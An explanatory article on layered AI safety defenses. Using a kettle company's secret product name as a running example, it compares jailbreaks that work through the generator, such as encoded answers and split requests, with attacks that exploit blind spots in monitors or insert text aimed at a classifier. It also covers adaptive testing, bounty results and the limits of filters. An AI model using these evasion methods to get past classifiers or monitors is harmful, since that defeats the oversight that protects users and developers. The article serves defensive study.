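# Attacking the generator versus attacking the monitor in layered AI defenses

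## What a generator and a monitor are, and two ways to get past them

Companies that offer large language models to the public often add programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. The model that writes the answer or proposes an action is the generator. A monitor is any separate check that can flag or block what passes into or out of the generator. The generator and all its monitors make up the stack. Layering defenses this way comes from computer security, where engineers call it defense in depth. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where every slice has holes and the designer hopes that the holes do not line up.

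Outsiders attack such systems mainly through jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a system to do what its safeguards forbid, and a universal jailbreak works across most requests in a domain. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to turn the agent against its own user. Either way, the attacker has to deal with both the generator and the monitors. The attacker can steer the generator into output that the monitor misjudges, or exploit a weakness in the monitor itself. Defenders need different repairs for each route, because a better monitor helps little if the text it receives contains nothing to detect.

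Suppose a kettle company's AI assistant answers customers on the website and also helps staff prepare the launch of a new kettle called Larkspur. The name is in the assistant's working documents, but the assistant must not reveal it before the launch. A customer wants to know the name.

### The parts of a stack

An input classifier checks the customer's question first. It is a monitor that reads only the request and scores how likely it is to be harmful. Such classifiers are often language models themselves. Anthropic describes the ones around Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, as smaller AI systems that check for potentially harmful cybersecurity tasks during the interaction. The developer sets the threshold score at which a request is blocked. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose a larger "safety margin" than for its earlier models, so the classifiers also block some benign and low-risk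 requests that are close to harmful ones. A kettle company that did the same would turn away some customers who only want the name of last year's kettle. Blocking a harmless request like this is called a false refusal.

A request that passes the monitor reaches the generator, which is trained to refuse some requests itself, without a separate program. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes biological safety training that the company keeps separate from its classifier training to lower the failure correlation, the degree to which the layers miss the same requests.

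While the generator writes, a probe can read its activations, the numbers the network computes internally at each step. According to Anthropic's plain-language account, a dubious request can produce a pattern in these activations that amounts to "this seems harmful." The probe is very simple. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the version in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability. During training, the researchers averaged the sums over neighboring tokens before converting them, so that one extreme value could not cause a whole answer to be flagged. A probe on the kettle assistant might respond to activations associated with the secret name even when the answer does not spell it out.

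The last layer is a monitor that reads what the generator has written. It can be an output classifier, which reads only the answer, or an exchange classifier, which also reads the request. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) combined an input classifier with an output classifier that scored the answer while the generator was still producing it. Their jobs overlapped because the input classifier could also catch attempts to get around the output classifier.

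Real deployments complicate this order. OpenAI says that in higher-risk uses of GPT-6 Astra, a suspicious pattern of activations pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. All conversations also go through a two-tier monitor, in which fast classifiers pick out the relevant topics and a slower reasoning model decides what to block. Cunningham and colleagues likewise send an exchange to a compute-intensive classifier only if a lighter one has flagged it. In this arrangement, called a cascade, an attacker only has to get past the first monitor, because content it doesn't flag never reaches the second. If each monitor checked everything and could block on its own, the attacker would have to get past both.

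The remedy is to set the lightweight monitor's threshold low. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming (attacks by testers working for the developer), which meant sending about a tenth of all traffic onward. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) shows the effect of a poor gate. In an early version of the defense, a classifier decided which requests needed defending. It cleared 116 of the 300 harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test collection, and these went to the model with no protection. The final version hardens every request and reviews the response before release.

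The reviewer in that defense is the generator itself, which re-reads its own answer in a fresh context containing only the answer and an instruction to look for harm. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) instead ask Claude to assess the whole conversation straight after it has responded. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It seems reasonable to count both methods as monitors, since each produces its verdict in a separate step, even though no second model is involved. Only the self-assessment receives the attacker's own words.

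### When the stack releases an answer

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, a companion paper to their article on layered defenses, give a formal definition that makes the rest easier to state. Write q for the request and m for the generator, so that m(q) is its answer. The input classifier gives the request a score I(q) between 0 and 1, and the output classifier gives the answer a score O(m(q)) on the same scale. With thresholds a and b, the stack releases the answer only if

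I(q) < a and O(m(q)) < b

and otherwise returns nothing. A probe that can block adds one more condition of the same form, and so does an exchange classifier, whose score depends on both q and m(q). The generator's own refusals need no condition. A refusal is simply one of the values that m(q) can take, and releasing it does no harm.

A separate function, H(q₀, r), measures harm, where q₀ is the request the attacker had in mind before disguising it and r is the response the attacker gets back. The kettle customer's q₀ is "What is the new model called?", whatever question the customer ends up sending. An attack succeeds only if r is a harmful answer to q₀, so a test doesn't count cases where the disguise hid the request so well that the generator answered a different, harmless question. In the experiments, a language model stood in for H. It was given the original request and the answer but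 not the altered request, and an answer counted only if it got top marks for being both specific and convincing.

Attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, is therefore a stricter measure than the share of requests that get past a filter. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) makes the same point and also shows how easily the measure can go wrong. The model that graded the responses refused to grade 240 of 8,003. Counting those refusals as failed attacks would have made the reported success rate for each defense 7 to 9 points too low.

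The function H depends on the attacker's real request and the answer, while O depends only on the answer, so O can go wrong for two reasons. The answer may not contain enough information to show that it is harmful, in which case no classifier that reads only answers could catch it without also blocking many harmless ones. Or the answer may contain enough information, but the classifier still scores it wrongly. An exchange classifier has more information because it also reads the request, but it receives the disguised request q rather than the real one, q₀.

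### Telling the attacks apart

Suppose first that the customer talks the assistant into writing "The new kettle is called Larkspur." The output classifier finds the name and blocks the answer. This is a plain jailbreak, which defeats the generator but not the stack as a whole. Published jailbreak results often cover only the generator. For instance, the jailbreak scores in OpenAI's card come from the model without its production safeguards.

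An attack through the generator makes it produce harmful output in a form that the monitor misjudges. Say the customer sets up a guessing game around a numbered list of flowers, and the assistant replies "number seven." This gives the customer the name, but the output classifier receives only two harmless words. Cunningham and colleagues found attacks of this kind against the previous generation of their own classifiers, including disguised answers that nobody could interpret without seeing the request.

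An attack on the monitor exploits a flaw that makes the monitor pass content it would otherwise block. Suppose the output classifier was trained on leaks in ordinary sentences and tends to miss names in tables. A customer who discovers this asks for a table, and the classifier lets the word Larkspur through in plain letters.

Two questions separate these cases. The first is whether the text would have fooled a careful human who saw exactly what the monitor saw. "Number seven" would have, but the table would not. The second is whether the same output would pass a different monitor. "Number seven" passes any monitor that reads only answers, including a crude search for the word "Larkspur", which catches the table at once. The comparison is fair only if the second monitor gets the same text as the first. If it also gets the request, "number seven" may not pass, and the defender can conclude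 that the problem was what the first monitor could read.

Neither question is perfect. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested four detectors of prompt injections and noted that many of the injections that got through were not obviously harmful, so a detector could not flag them, especially out of context, without many more false alarms. A careful human with the same text would presumably have hesitated too, so it would be misleading to count all of these misses as flaws in the detectors. The second question's weakness is that monitors can share flaws. McKenzie and colleagues developed an attack against one stack, and it still succeeded on 33% of requests against another. An output that passes two monitors may be well disguised, or it may exploit a flaw they share. When the two questions give different answers, it is safer to rely on the one about the human.

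Some cases fall between the two. Cunningham and colleagues point out that many disguises can be undone without any context. If the assistant writes the name with spaces between the letters, any human can read it, and a monitor that misses it has a flaw, even though the generator wrote the name that way. Whether the attack counts as one on the generator or on the monitor depends on why the monitor erred, not on which of them produced the unusual text.

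This matters in the mixed case, where the attacker reaches the output monitor through the generator. An outsider normally has no other way to reach it, because everything the monitor reads comes from the generator. To exploit a flaw in the monitor, the attacker may have to make the generator write an answer that contains both the harmful content and some text whose only use is to lower the monitor's score. In the kettle shop, the assistant would write "Larkspur" plainly and add a passage that means nothing to the customer but makes the classifier misjudge the answer. Judged by the cause of the error, this is an attack on the monitor, but because it passes through the generator, the defender can stop it in more than one place. The attack fails if the classifier doesn't have the flaw, if the generator doesn't reproduce the extra passage, or if an input classifier detects the request for it.

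| Attack | What the answer contains | Would it fool a careful human with the same text? | Would it pass another monitor with the same text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain jailbreak | The name in a sentence | No, and the monitor blocks it | No |
| Through the generator | "Number seven" | Yes | Yes |
| On the monitor | The name in a table | No | Only if it shares the flaw |
| Mixed | The name, plus text aimed at the monitor | No | Only if it shares the flaw |

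### What the attacker can see

How hard these attacks are depends on what the attacker learns from a failed attempt. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute how any change to the input would alter the result. At the next level, the attacker can only send inputs and see the resulting scores. At the most restricted level, the attacker sees only the final output, which is either a text or a yes or no. A score is much more useful to the attacker than a yes or no. If a customer sees the kettle filter's score fall from 0.9 to 0.7, they know the last change helped, even though the filter blocked both attempts.

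A stack adds another dimension to the attacker's access, which McKenzie and colleagues call separability. Attackers with separable access can query each layer on its own. Complete products rarely allow this, but some companies offer moderation classifiers as separate services. With semi-separable access, the attacker has to send everything through the whole stack but can tell which layer refused. With inseparable access, the attacker can't tell which layer refused. If the kettle assistant always replies "I can't help with that," the customer doesn't know whether the question or the answer triggered the refusal. If the customer instead sees a message that the output filter withheld a response, they know that the generator has already complied.

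Some current products reveal which layer refused a request. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal by a classifier usually names the policy area concerned, such as cyber or biological harm, and can arrive before any output or partway through an answer. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain that developers can use this category to tell which classifier fired and to distinguish its refusal from one by the model itself. This information has a legitimate use, because developers can send a blocked request to another model. McKenzie and colleagues instead recommend giving every kind of refusal the same format and response time.

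A company that prefers to be informative should at least test its defenses on the assumption that attackers have the same information. OpenAI gave its outside testers feedback on blocking decisions at different stages of the stack. Much of its internal testing went further and used the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and the internal safeguard policies, neither of which outsiders can see. Such tests will tend to make a stack look weaker than it is against ordinary outsiders, but that is a better error than making it look stronger.

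### Fixed and adaptive tests

The easiest way to test a defense is to run a collection of attacks that have worked before and count how many get through. An adaptive attacker instead knows the defense and adjusts to it. The kettle company could run five hundred questions that had extracted secrets from other assistants, see its classifier block every one, and still learn nothing about tables, because nobody had a reason to ask for a table until this classifier existed.

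The score on a fixed test also depends on which model the attacks were written to defeat. In OpenAI's fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0%. The card warns that older models should be expected to score low, because attacker models produced these prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. Some of the difference is surely real improvement, and half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. But the set doesn't measure how well an attacker who studied Astra would do. To test that, OpenAI uses attackers that respond to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passes only if none of n attempts succeeds. This standard is demanding, since a model facing a hundred independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would pass only about 37% of the time.

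The two kinds of test can give very different results. Nasr and colleagues took 12 published defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and got above 90% against most of them with adaptive attacks. Attacks that could see the detector's confidence score succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four detectors and 71% of the time against the fourth. Against a complete stack, McKenzie and colleagues report a 0% success rate for the best conventional attack and 71% for one that adapted to the layers and could tell which of them had refused. They had allowed their classifiers to refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than a commercial product could tolerate, which favored the defense.

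These figures do not predict how a large company's stack would fare, because Nasr and colleagues evaluated the defenses one at a time and gave the attacker ample computing power, and the stack that McKenzie and colleagues attacked was made of fairly small open models. The results do show that a good score on a fixed test is not good evidence that a system is secure. Failing such a test is enough to show that a defense is weak, but passing it shows only that the defense stops attacks that were already known.

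Running both tests on the same defense is more informative. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* does this and grades the responses in both tests with the same classifier, so a change in the score reflects the attacker's adaptation rather than a change of grader. The classifier is not part of the defense. If it were, the defense could look strong merely by refusing whatever the classifier would mark as harmful.

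## The case for letting the monitor carry most of the load

People who want to rely mostly on the monitor point out that a generator has to be good at nearly everything its users ask for, while a monitor only has to decide whether an exchange should go through. The kettle company's assistant has to explain warranties, draft launch plans and stay polite to irritated customers, and training it harder to protect one name could make it worse at any of these. The classifier only looks for leaks. If the classifier starts to miss leaks, the company can train a new one in a few days without changing the assistant.

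Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic write in a footnote that "classifier robustness is the primary determinant of overall system robustness." They needed this claim because they were comparing classifiers that guarded different models, which is fair only if the choice of model makes little difference. Their evidence comes from another Anthropic paper, *Constitutional Classifiers*, in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues added defenses one at a time and tested each version on a sample of red-teamers' prompts. Without any safety training, the generator gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts. Safety training cut this to 14%, adding an input classifier cut it to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

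The experiment may understate what a generator can contribute. Red-teamers had years of practice in getting past safety training but very little in getting past classifiers, which few products used at the time. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic expected jailbreakers to adapt. Most prompts also failed against the unprotected model, because the red-teamers had changed their questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful. Safety training therefore had few successful attacks to prevent.

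A monitor's job can be hard even when it is narrow. Anthropic wants its cyber classifiers for Fable 5 to block "high-risk dual use" work, such as writing exploits, which professional testers do every day with their clients' permission. Whether such a request is legitimate depends on who is asking and what they are authorized to do, and this often can't be determined from the text. The monitor has only the text to go on, so any rule Anthropic chooses will sometimes be wrong.

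### Repairs that leave the generator alone

The argument from speed has better evidence. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that it could often fix a weakness in its classifiers in 1 to 10 days. Training a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another hour or two. Most of the delay came from putting it into production.

To test this kind of repair, the company took about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming and split them by date. It had a language model write variations on the jailbreaks in the older half, trained a classifier on them, and tested it on the newer half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, while false positives on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The later attacks were new to the classifier, but the people who wrote them had never faced it, so they could not adapt to it. The test therefore shows that a repair can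 cover attacks similar to known ones, but not how long it would last against someone trying to get around it.

Two repairs to Fable 5 in 2026 show that changing a monitor can make a system either stricter or more permissive. In June, Amazon researchers reported a way past the model's cyber safeguards. By the end of the month, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also raised more false alarms in routine coding. In August, the company loosened a different monitor, which had blocked almost all biology questions when Fable 5 launched. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, producing new training data and retraining it. The number of biology requests that the system diverted to a less capable model fell by about 85%.

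Retraining the generator would have been a clumsier way to get the same results. When Sharma and colleagues tried fine-tuning a model on successful attacks, the improvement did not reliably carry over from one setting to another, such as from ordinary text to code. Changing the generator can also affect every other task it performs.

Separate monitors also let a company offer one generator under several sets of rules. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for organizations Anthropic has approved. If the generator had to provide all the protection, Anthropic would need a second generator for the approved organizations.

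### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic's classifiers begin with a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what to block and allow. The kettle company's constitution might forbid revealing the name of an unreleased product, and allow discussion of garden flowers and products already on sale. The permitted categories matter as much as the forbidden ones, because a classifier that had seen only examples of leaks might learn to block every mention of a larkspur, including one from a customer who wants to grow them.

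Sharma and colleagues turn the rules into training data with a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to help but not trained to refuse. The model writes requests in every category, both harmful and harmless, and then answers them. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognize the same content in many forms. They also have a model invent new attacks, and they add a large pool of harmless material to limit false refusals.

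Both classifiers are language models that the researchers fine-tune on these examples. The input classifier reads the whole request and gives one verdict. The output classifier has a harder task, because it must judge an answer before the generator has finished it. If the full answer has T tokens and a label y, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, the training minimizes

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p_k), summed over k = 1, …, T

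Here p_k is the classifier's estimate, after reading only the first k tokens, of the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. L_NTP is the penalty for predicting the next token badly, weighted by λ. This term keeps the classifier from drifting too far from normal language modeling.

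In use, one high score is enough to stop the answer, and nothing the generator would have written afterwards can reverse the decision. The score that counts is therefore the highest so far. Training directly on that maximum proved unstable, since the classifier then learns only from the single position where the score peaked. Sharma and colleagues start with the score at each position and gradually shift to the running maximum:

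p_k = (1 − ω) · s_k + ω · max(s_1, …, s_k)

where s_k is the classifier's raw probability at token k, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

Stopping an answer partway doesn't help if the harmful part came first. The researchers checked for this by cutting off 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts where the output classifier would have stopped them. A language model judged 117 of the shortened answers harmful, or 1.17% of all attempts. This would be a worse problem in the kettle shop, where a single word gives the secret away, so the approach is better suited to secrets that take many paragraphs to tell.

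### The results of January 2025

In the first large test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate that 183 people actively took part and spent more than 3,000 hours in total. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that drew answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six questions, and only by combining several reports.

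The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would make it useless as a product. The researchers then built a more practical system with a longer list of permitted topics, recalibrated thresholds and smaller classifiers. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and used 23.7% more compute to produce answers. In automated tests it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, against 14% for the generator alone. The paper's abstract reports the 3,000 hours of human attacks and the small rise in refusals a few lines apart, but it was the prototype that withstood those attacks, and the small rise was measured on the later system.

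A later public challenge invited more people to attack a system that blocks questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reports that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions, but only four got past them on all eight. The company estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. Skilled people could therefore find universal jailbreaks, but the answers these jailbreaks produced usually contained less detail than an unguarded model would give.

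Defenders of monitors can accept some leaks because they worry mostly about long projects. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple calculation, in which an attacker must complete N steps in a row and asks for help with each. With an unguarded model, each step succeeds 95% of the time. Against the prototype, they assume that the attacker gets full detail 60% of the time and partial detail otherwise, and that partial detail gives a 50% chance of success. The chance of completing a step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Over 50 steps, this modest drop from 0.95 makes the attacker tens of thousands of times less likely to finish.

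The calculation depends heavily on the attacker having only one try at each step. The researchers acknowledge that a real attacker could notice a failure, ask again and continue. The calculation still explains why they count universal jailbreaks separately from single leaks. The kettle company can't rely on the same reasoning, because its attacker needs only one step.

### Harmful content that appears only in the exchange

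Further testing found two weaknesses in the pair of input and output classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered pieces of harmful content through a longer request. The input classifier found nothing harmful in any one place, but the generator put the pieces together. Other attackers got the generator to give answers like "number seven," which make sense only when read with the request.

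Both are attacks through the generator. The harmful content first appears when the generator assembles or encodes it, and each classifier receives text that looks harmless by itself. It is less certain that split requests belong in this category, because a patient human reader could sometimes put the pieces together, and a monitor that fails to do so has a weakness of its own. But a better input classifier would be an awkward fix, because it would have to predict what the generator would do with the pieces.

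Cunningham and colleagues chose to repair the defense with an exchange classifier, which replaces the input classifier and can work without the output classifier. It checks the request, then checks the answer in small batches as the generator writes, always alongside the request. Split requests become easier to detect once the answer begins, because the generator often reassembles the pieces in a form that resembles a cipher, and the classifier has already learned to block ciphers. The researchers didn't have to train a new kind of model, because their existing input classifier worked when they gave it both sides of the conversation.

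An exchange classifier can tell a "number seven" that leaks the name from one that directs a customer to the repair counter. It also has a chance against private codes. An outsider normally has to explain a code in the conversation before the generator can use it, so a monitor that reads everything the generator reads will have the explanation too, though it may not be capable enough to apply it. The exchange classifier in this test was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, and it guarded the much larger Claude Opus 4. An attacker can look for disguises that the large model can follow and the small one can't, but Cunningham and colleagues found that the disguises they measured also made the generator's answers considerably less accurate.

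### Paying for the better monitor

The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the pair it replaced, because it read the answers with a larger model. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute with a cascade, in which a first classifier that needs little compute flags exchanges for a second check. The first classifier can raise many false alarms, since each one leads to that check rather than to a refusal.

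Suppose running the second-stage classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute. The first-stage classifier takes about a third as much and reads everything, and the second stage reads only the tenth of traffic that the first flags. The total is 1/3 + 1/10, or about 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. Making the second-stage classifier better would therefore add little to the total, while a more efficient first stage would reduce it a lot. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, although a newer, more efficient second-stage model accounted for a threefold reduction by itself.

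The production system replaced the lightweight classifier with a probe, which adds almost no compute because it reuses the generator's activations. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic. According to Anthropic, the complete system uses roughly 1% as much compute as running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

The first tier of OpenAI's two-tier monitor looks for topics, such as biology, while the first stage of Cunningham and colleagues' cascade looks for attempts to obtain harmful content. Recognizing a topic is easier and requires less frequent retraining, but it sends many innocent biology students' questions to the second tier and misses requests that disguise their topic. In the kettle shop, a topic filter would pass on every conversation about new products, while a filter like the cascade's would pass on only those that look like attempts to get the name.

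### What the red-team counts can support

Cunningham and colleagues offered bounties for attacks on all four systems. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The intervals below are a rough addition to their figures, and show the range of underlying discovery rates reasonably compatible with each count, assuming discoveries are independent rare events.

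| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 100,000 queries | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

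The rates fall in the order the researchers hoped for, but the intervals overlap a great deal. If the production system were as vulnerable as the original pair, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in seven. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. Chance would produce that large an advantage over the original pair only about one time in twenty. So the newer designs are probably better than the original, but we can't tell from these counts which is best. The intervals are also too narrow, because one skilled participant may send thousands of related queries and account for several discoveries.

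The guarded model also changed twice across the tests, and the table can't correct for that. A more capable generator may refuse more attacks, but it may also be better at following a complicated disguise, so it's hard to tell which system the changes favored. Cunningham and colleagues set aside the difference between the first two models, arguing that the classifier matters most. That may be true, but it is also what a defender of monitors would want these tests to show.

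The bounty terms also changed. For the cascade and the production system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, which should have made attacks easier to develop. It raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid more for universal jailbreaks, but less for attacks that answered fewer questions. Some participants may therefore have stopped pursuing or reporting partial successes that would have counted as high-risk vulnerabilities.

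Even the number of queries is an imperfect measure of effort. Participants sent the production system about 198,000 queries in an estimated 1,736 hours, or almost two a minute, which suggests that many used scripts. A script that sends thousands of poor attempts lowers the success rate per query without making the system safer. Time to discovery avoids this problem but has others. The four attacks that got answers to every question against the old pair took an average of 27 hours to find, by the attackers' own reports, while the one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The single high-risk vulnerability in the production system took 30 hours.

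The fall in refusals is also smaller than it first appears. Anthropic describes the production system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the version of the old pair that Cunningham and colleagues tested refused only 0.073% of production traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The saving in computation is much larger and doesn't depend on a handful of discoveries.

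### Traffic the monitor never reads

A monitor that is separate from the generator can also be missing. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's biology classifiers did not run on those chats for 11 months. In a smaller failure, one report in the first bounty program seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Safety training has an advantage here because it is part of the generator.

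A classifier that reads one exchange can also miss harm that an attacker spreads over many. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, describes a system that entered public beta in November and looks for misuse across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. Such a monitor has more evidence than a classifier that reads one exchange, but the attacker already has some of the answers by the time a pattern emerges.

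In the self-assessment method of Zhang and colleagues, Claude reviews a conversation it has just had. Since June 2026 the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. The review takes little extra compute because the model already has the conversation in memory. Because the same model does both jobs, the reviewer improves whenever the generator does, and there is no gap in ability between a large generator and a small monitor. But the company loses the ability to retrain the reviewer without retraining the generator, which was part of the original case for monitors.

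### Experts outside the bounty program

The most direct objection to relying on monitors is in another footnote by Cunningham and colleagues. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty hunters had sent it 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak that drew answers comparable to an unguarded model's on every question, so a bounty program can evidently miss jailbreaks that better-equipped attackers can find.

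This limits how reassuring the production system's record is. Its bounty result is better than the cascade's, since no attack answered all eight questions even at half the detail. But the result comes from the same kind of program, with about a third as many queries. The researchers report no attack on the production system by the experts who had beaten the cascade, so it would be unwise to assume those experts would fail.

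Anthropic replies that a breakable monitor can be enough if universal jailbreaks take a lot of effort to find and the company closes them quickly. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic expected that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available no more than one day in every five to ten. If each repair takes five days, the company can stay within that limit only if new public jailbreaks appear at most once every 25 to 50 days. The limit doesn't cover jailbreaks that their finders keep secret, which the company judged a less likely threat. The estimate also dates from a time when people took weeks to find a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company's automated red-teaming now equals or beats the best bounty submissions within two days.

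Cunningham and colleagues conclude that their classifiers are practical and effective safeguards for models in production, though they acknowledge that no defense is perfectly robust. For a company that has to stop long, detailed assistance with weapons at a price its customers will accept, the evidence supports that conclusion. It gives less support to the stronger claim that the generator hardly matters. Their suggestions for future work include using the classifier's signals to guide how the generator writes, and training the generator to resist requests for disguised answers.

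## The case for making the generator itself hold

Some researchers would start with the generator instead of leaving its training for future work. They argue that a monitor is usually a language model too, so attackers can fool it like any other. If it is also weaker than the generator, the generator can write things the monitor can't read. But if the generator refuses to produce harmful output, or doesn't know how to, there is no harmful output for the monitor to miss.

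Experiments support the claim that monitors are easy to fool, and mathematical proofs show that a weak monitor can't read everything. The hard part is building a generator that resists attack.

### Judges that change their verdict with the style

Many monitors are guard models, language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Researchers also use these models as judges to grade the results of attacks. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four openly available judges on 100 human-labeled answers, half of them harmful. They then had another language model rewrite every answer as a bulleted list, a news report or a story. New human labels for the rewritten answers matched the originals at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting rarely changed whether an answer was harmful.

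In a separate test, the researchers added text aimed at the judge and left the harmful content in place. The table shows the share of harmful answers each judge passed as safe.

| Judge | Original answers | Rewritten as stories | Worst of three kinds of added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 24% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |

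With only 50 harmful answers, each one is worth two percentage points. LLaMA Guard caught one more of them when they were written as stories, while the HarmBench classifier caught twelve fewer. The HarmBench classifier also flagged fewer harmless answers in that style, so the style seems to have made it less likely to flag any answer, harmful or not. A company could correct for this with a lower threshold if it knew which style to expect.

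WildGuard was the most accurate of the four judges on the original answers but the worst once the researchers attacked it, so a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to its accuracy under attack. Even the HarmBench classifier, which seemed the most robust, missed 94% of harmful answers when the researchers made one of the additions much longer.

Eiras and colleagues inserted the extra text themselves, but an outsider would have to make the generator write it, which is the mixed attack described earlier. They thought this was very likely to work against some models, and McKenzie and colleagues' attack on a complete stack suggests they were right. The judges are also fairly small open models, and a company that trains its own classifier on thousands of attacks should do better.

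The phrasing of an answer can vary even when nobody is attacking, and *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) argues that a guard model has to handle this natural variation before anyone can expect it to withstand deliberate attacks. Definitions of harm vary too. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found that they could learn from new information but seldom changed a verdict when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their existing assumptions. If the kettle company tells such a judge that "Larkspur" is a secret, the judge may still treat the word as the ordinary name of a flower.

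*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines what happens when the attack, the attacked model and the data all differ from those a judge normally handles. A change of model alone can ruin some classifiers. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) describes a simple classifier of online comments that uses a small language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers the model uses to represent text. The researchers shifted these numbers by increasing amounts to imitate model updates, without changing the classifier.

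Before any shift, the classifier had a 0.85 to 0.90 chance of scoring a random harmful comment above a random harmless one, where pure guessing gives 0.5. The largest shift cut that chance by about 40%, to barely better than guessing. Real updates may cause smaller shifts, or shifts that matter less. But the result suggests that a company may have to retrain some of its monitors whenever it changes the generator.

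A second monitor can sometimes reveal an attack on the first. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), an attack designed to fool one classifier lowered its scores to about 0.01, where they looked just like those of safe text. The same attack raised the average score of Llama Guard, which it did not target, from 0.05 to 0.78. A program that looked for unusual scores detected this rise in 14 of 40 runs, all using the same 22 examples. This result does not establish how often different models make the same mistakes.

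### Judging an answer by its text alone

Better training might fix any of these flaws, but *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to think that some would remain. It starts from the premise that harmful text is still harmful when encoded if the reader can decode it.

Suppose the generator can apply any reversible code that a user describes. Suppose also that if a filter forbids a text, it must forbid any coded version that the user can decode. If the filter forbids some text y, then for any other text z, there is a code that turns y into z. A user who knows that code can recover y from z, so the filter must forbid z too. A consistent filter must therefore forbid everything or nothing.

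In the kettle shop, "number seven" could mean Larkspur, but so could "we open at nine" if the customer and the assistant had agreed on that code. The output classifier can't determine what they agreed on.

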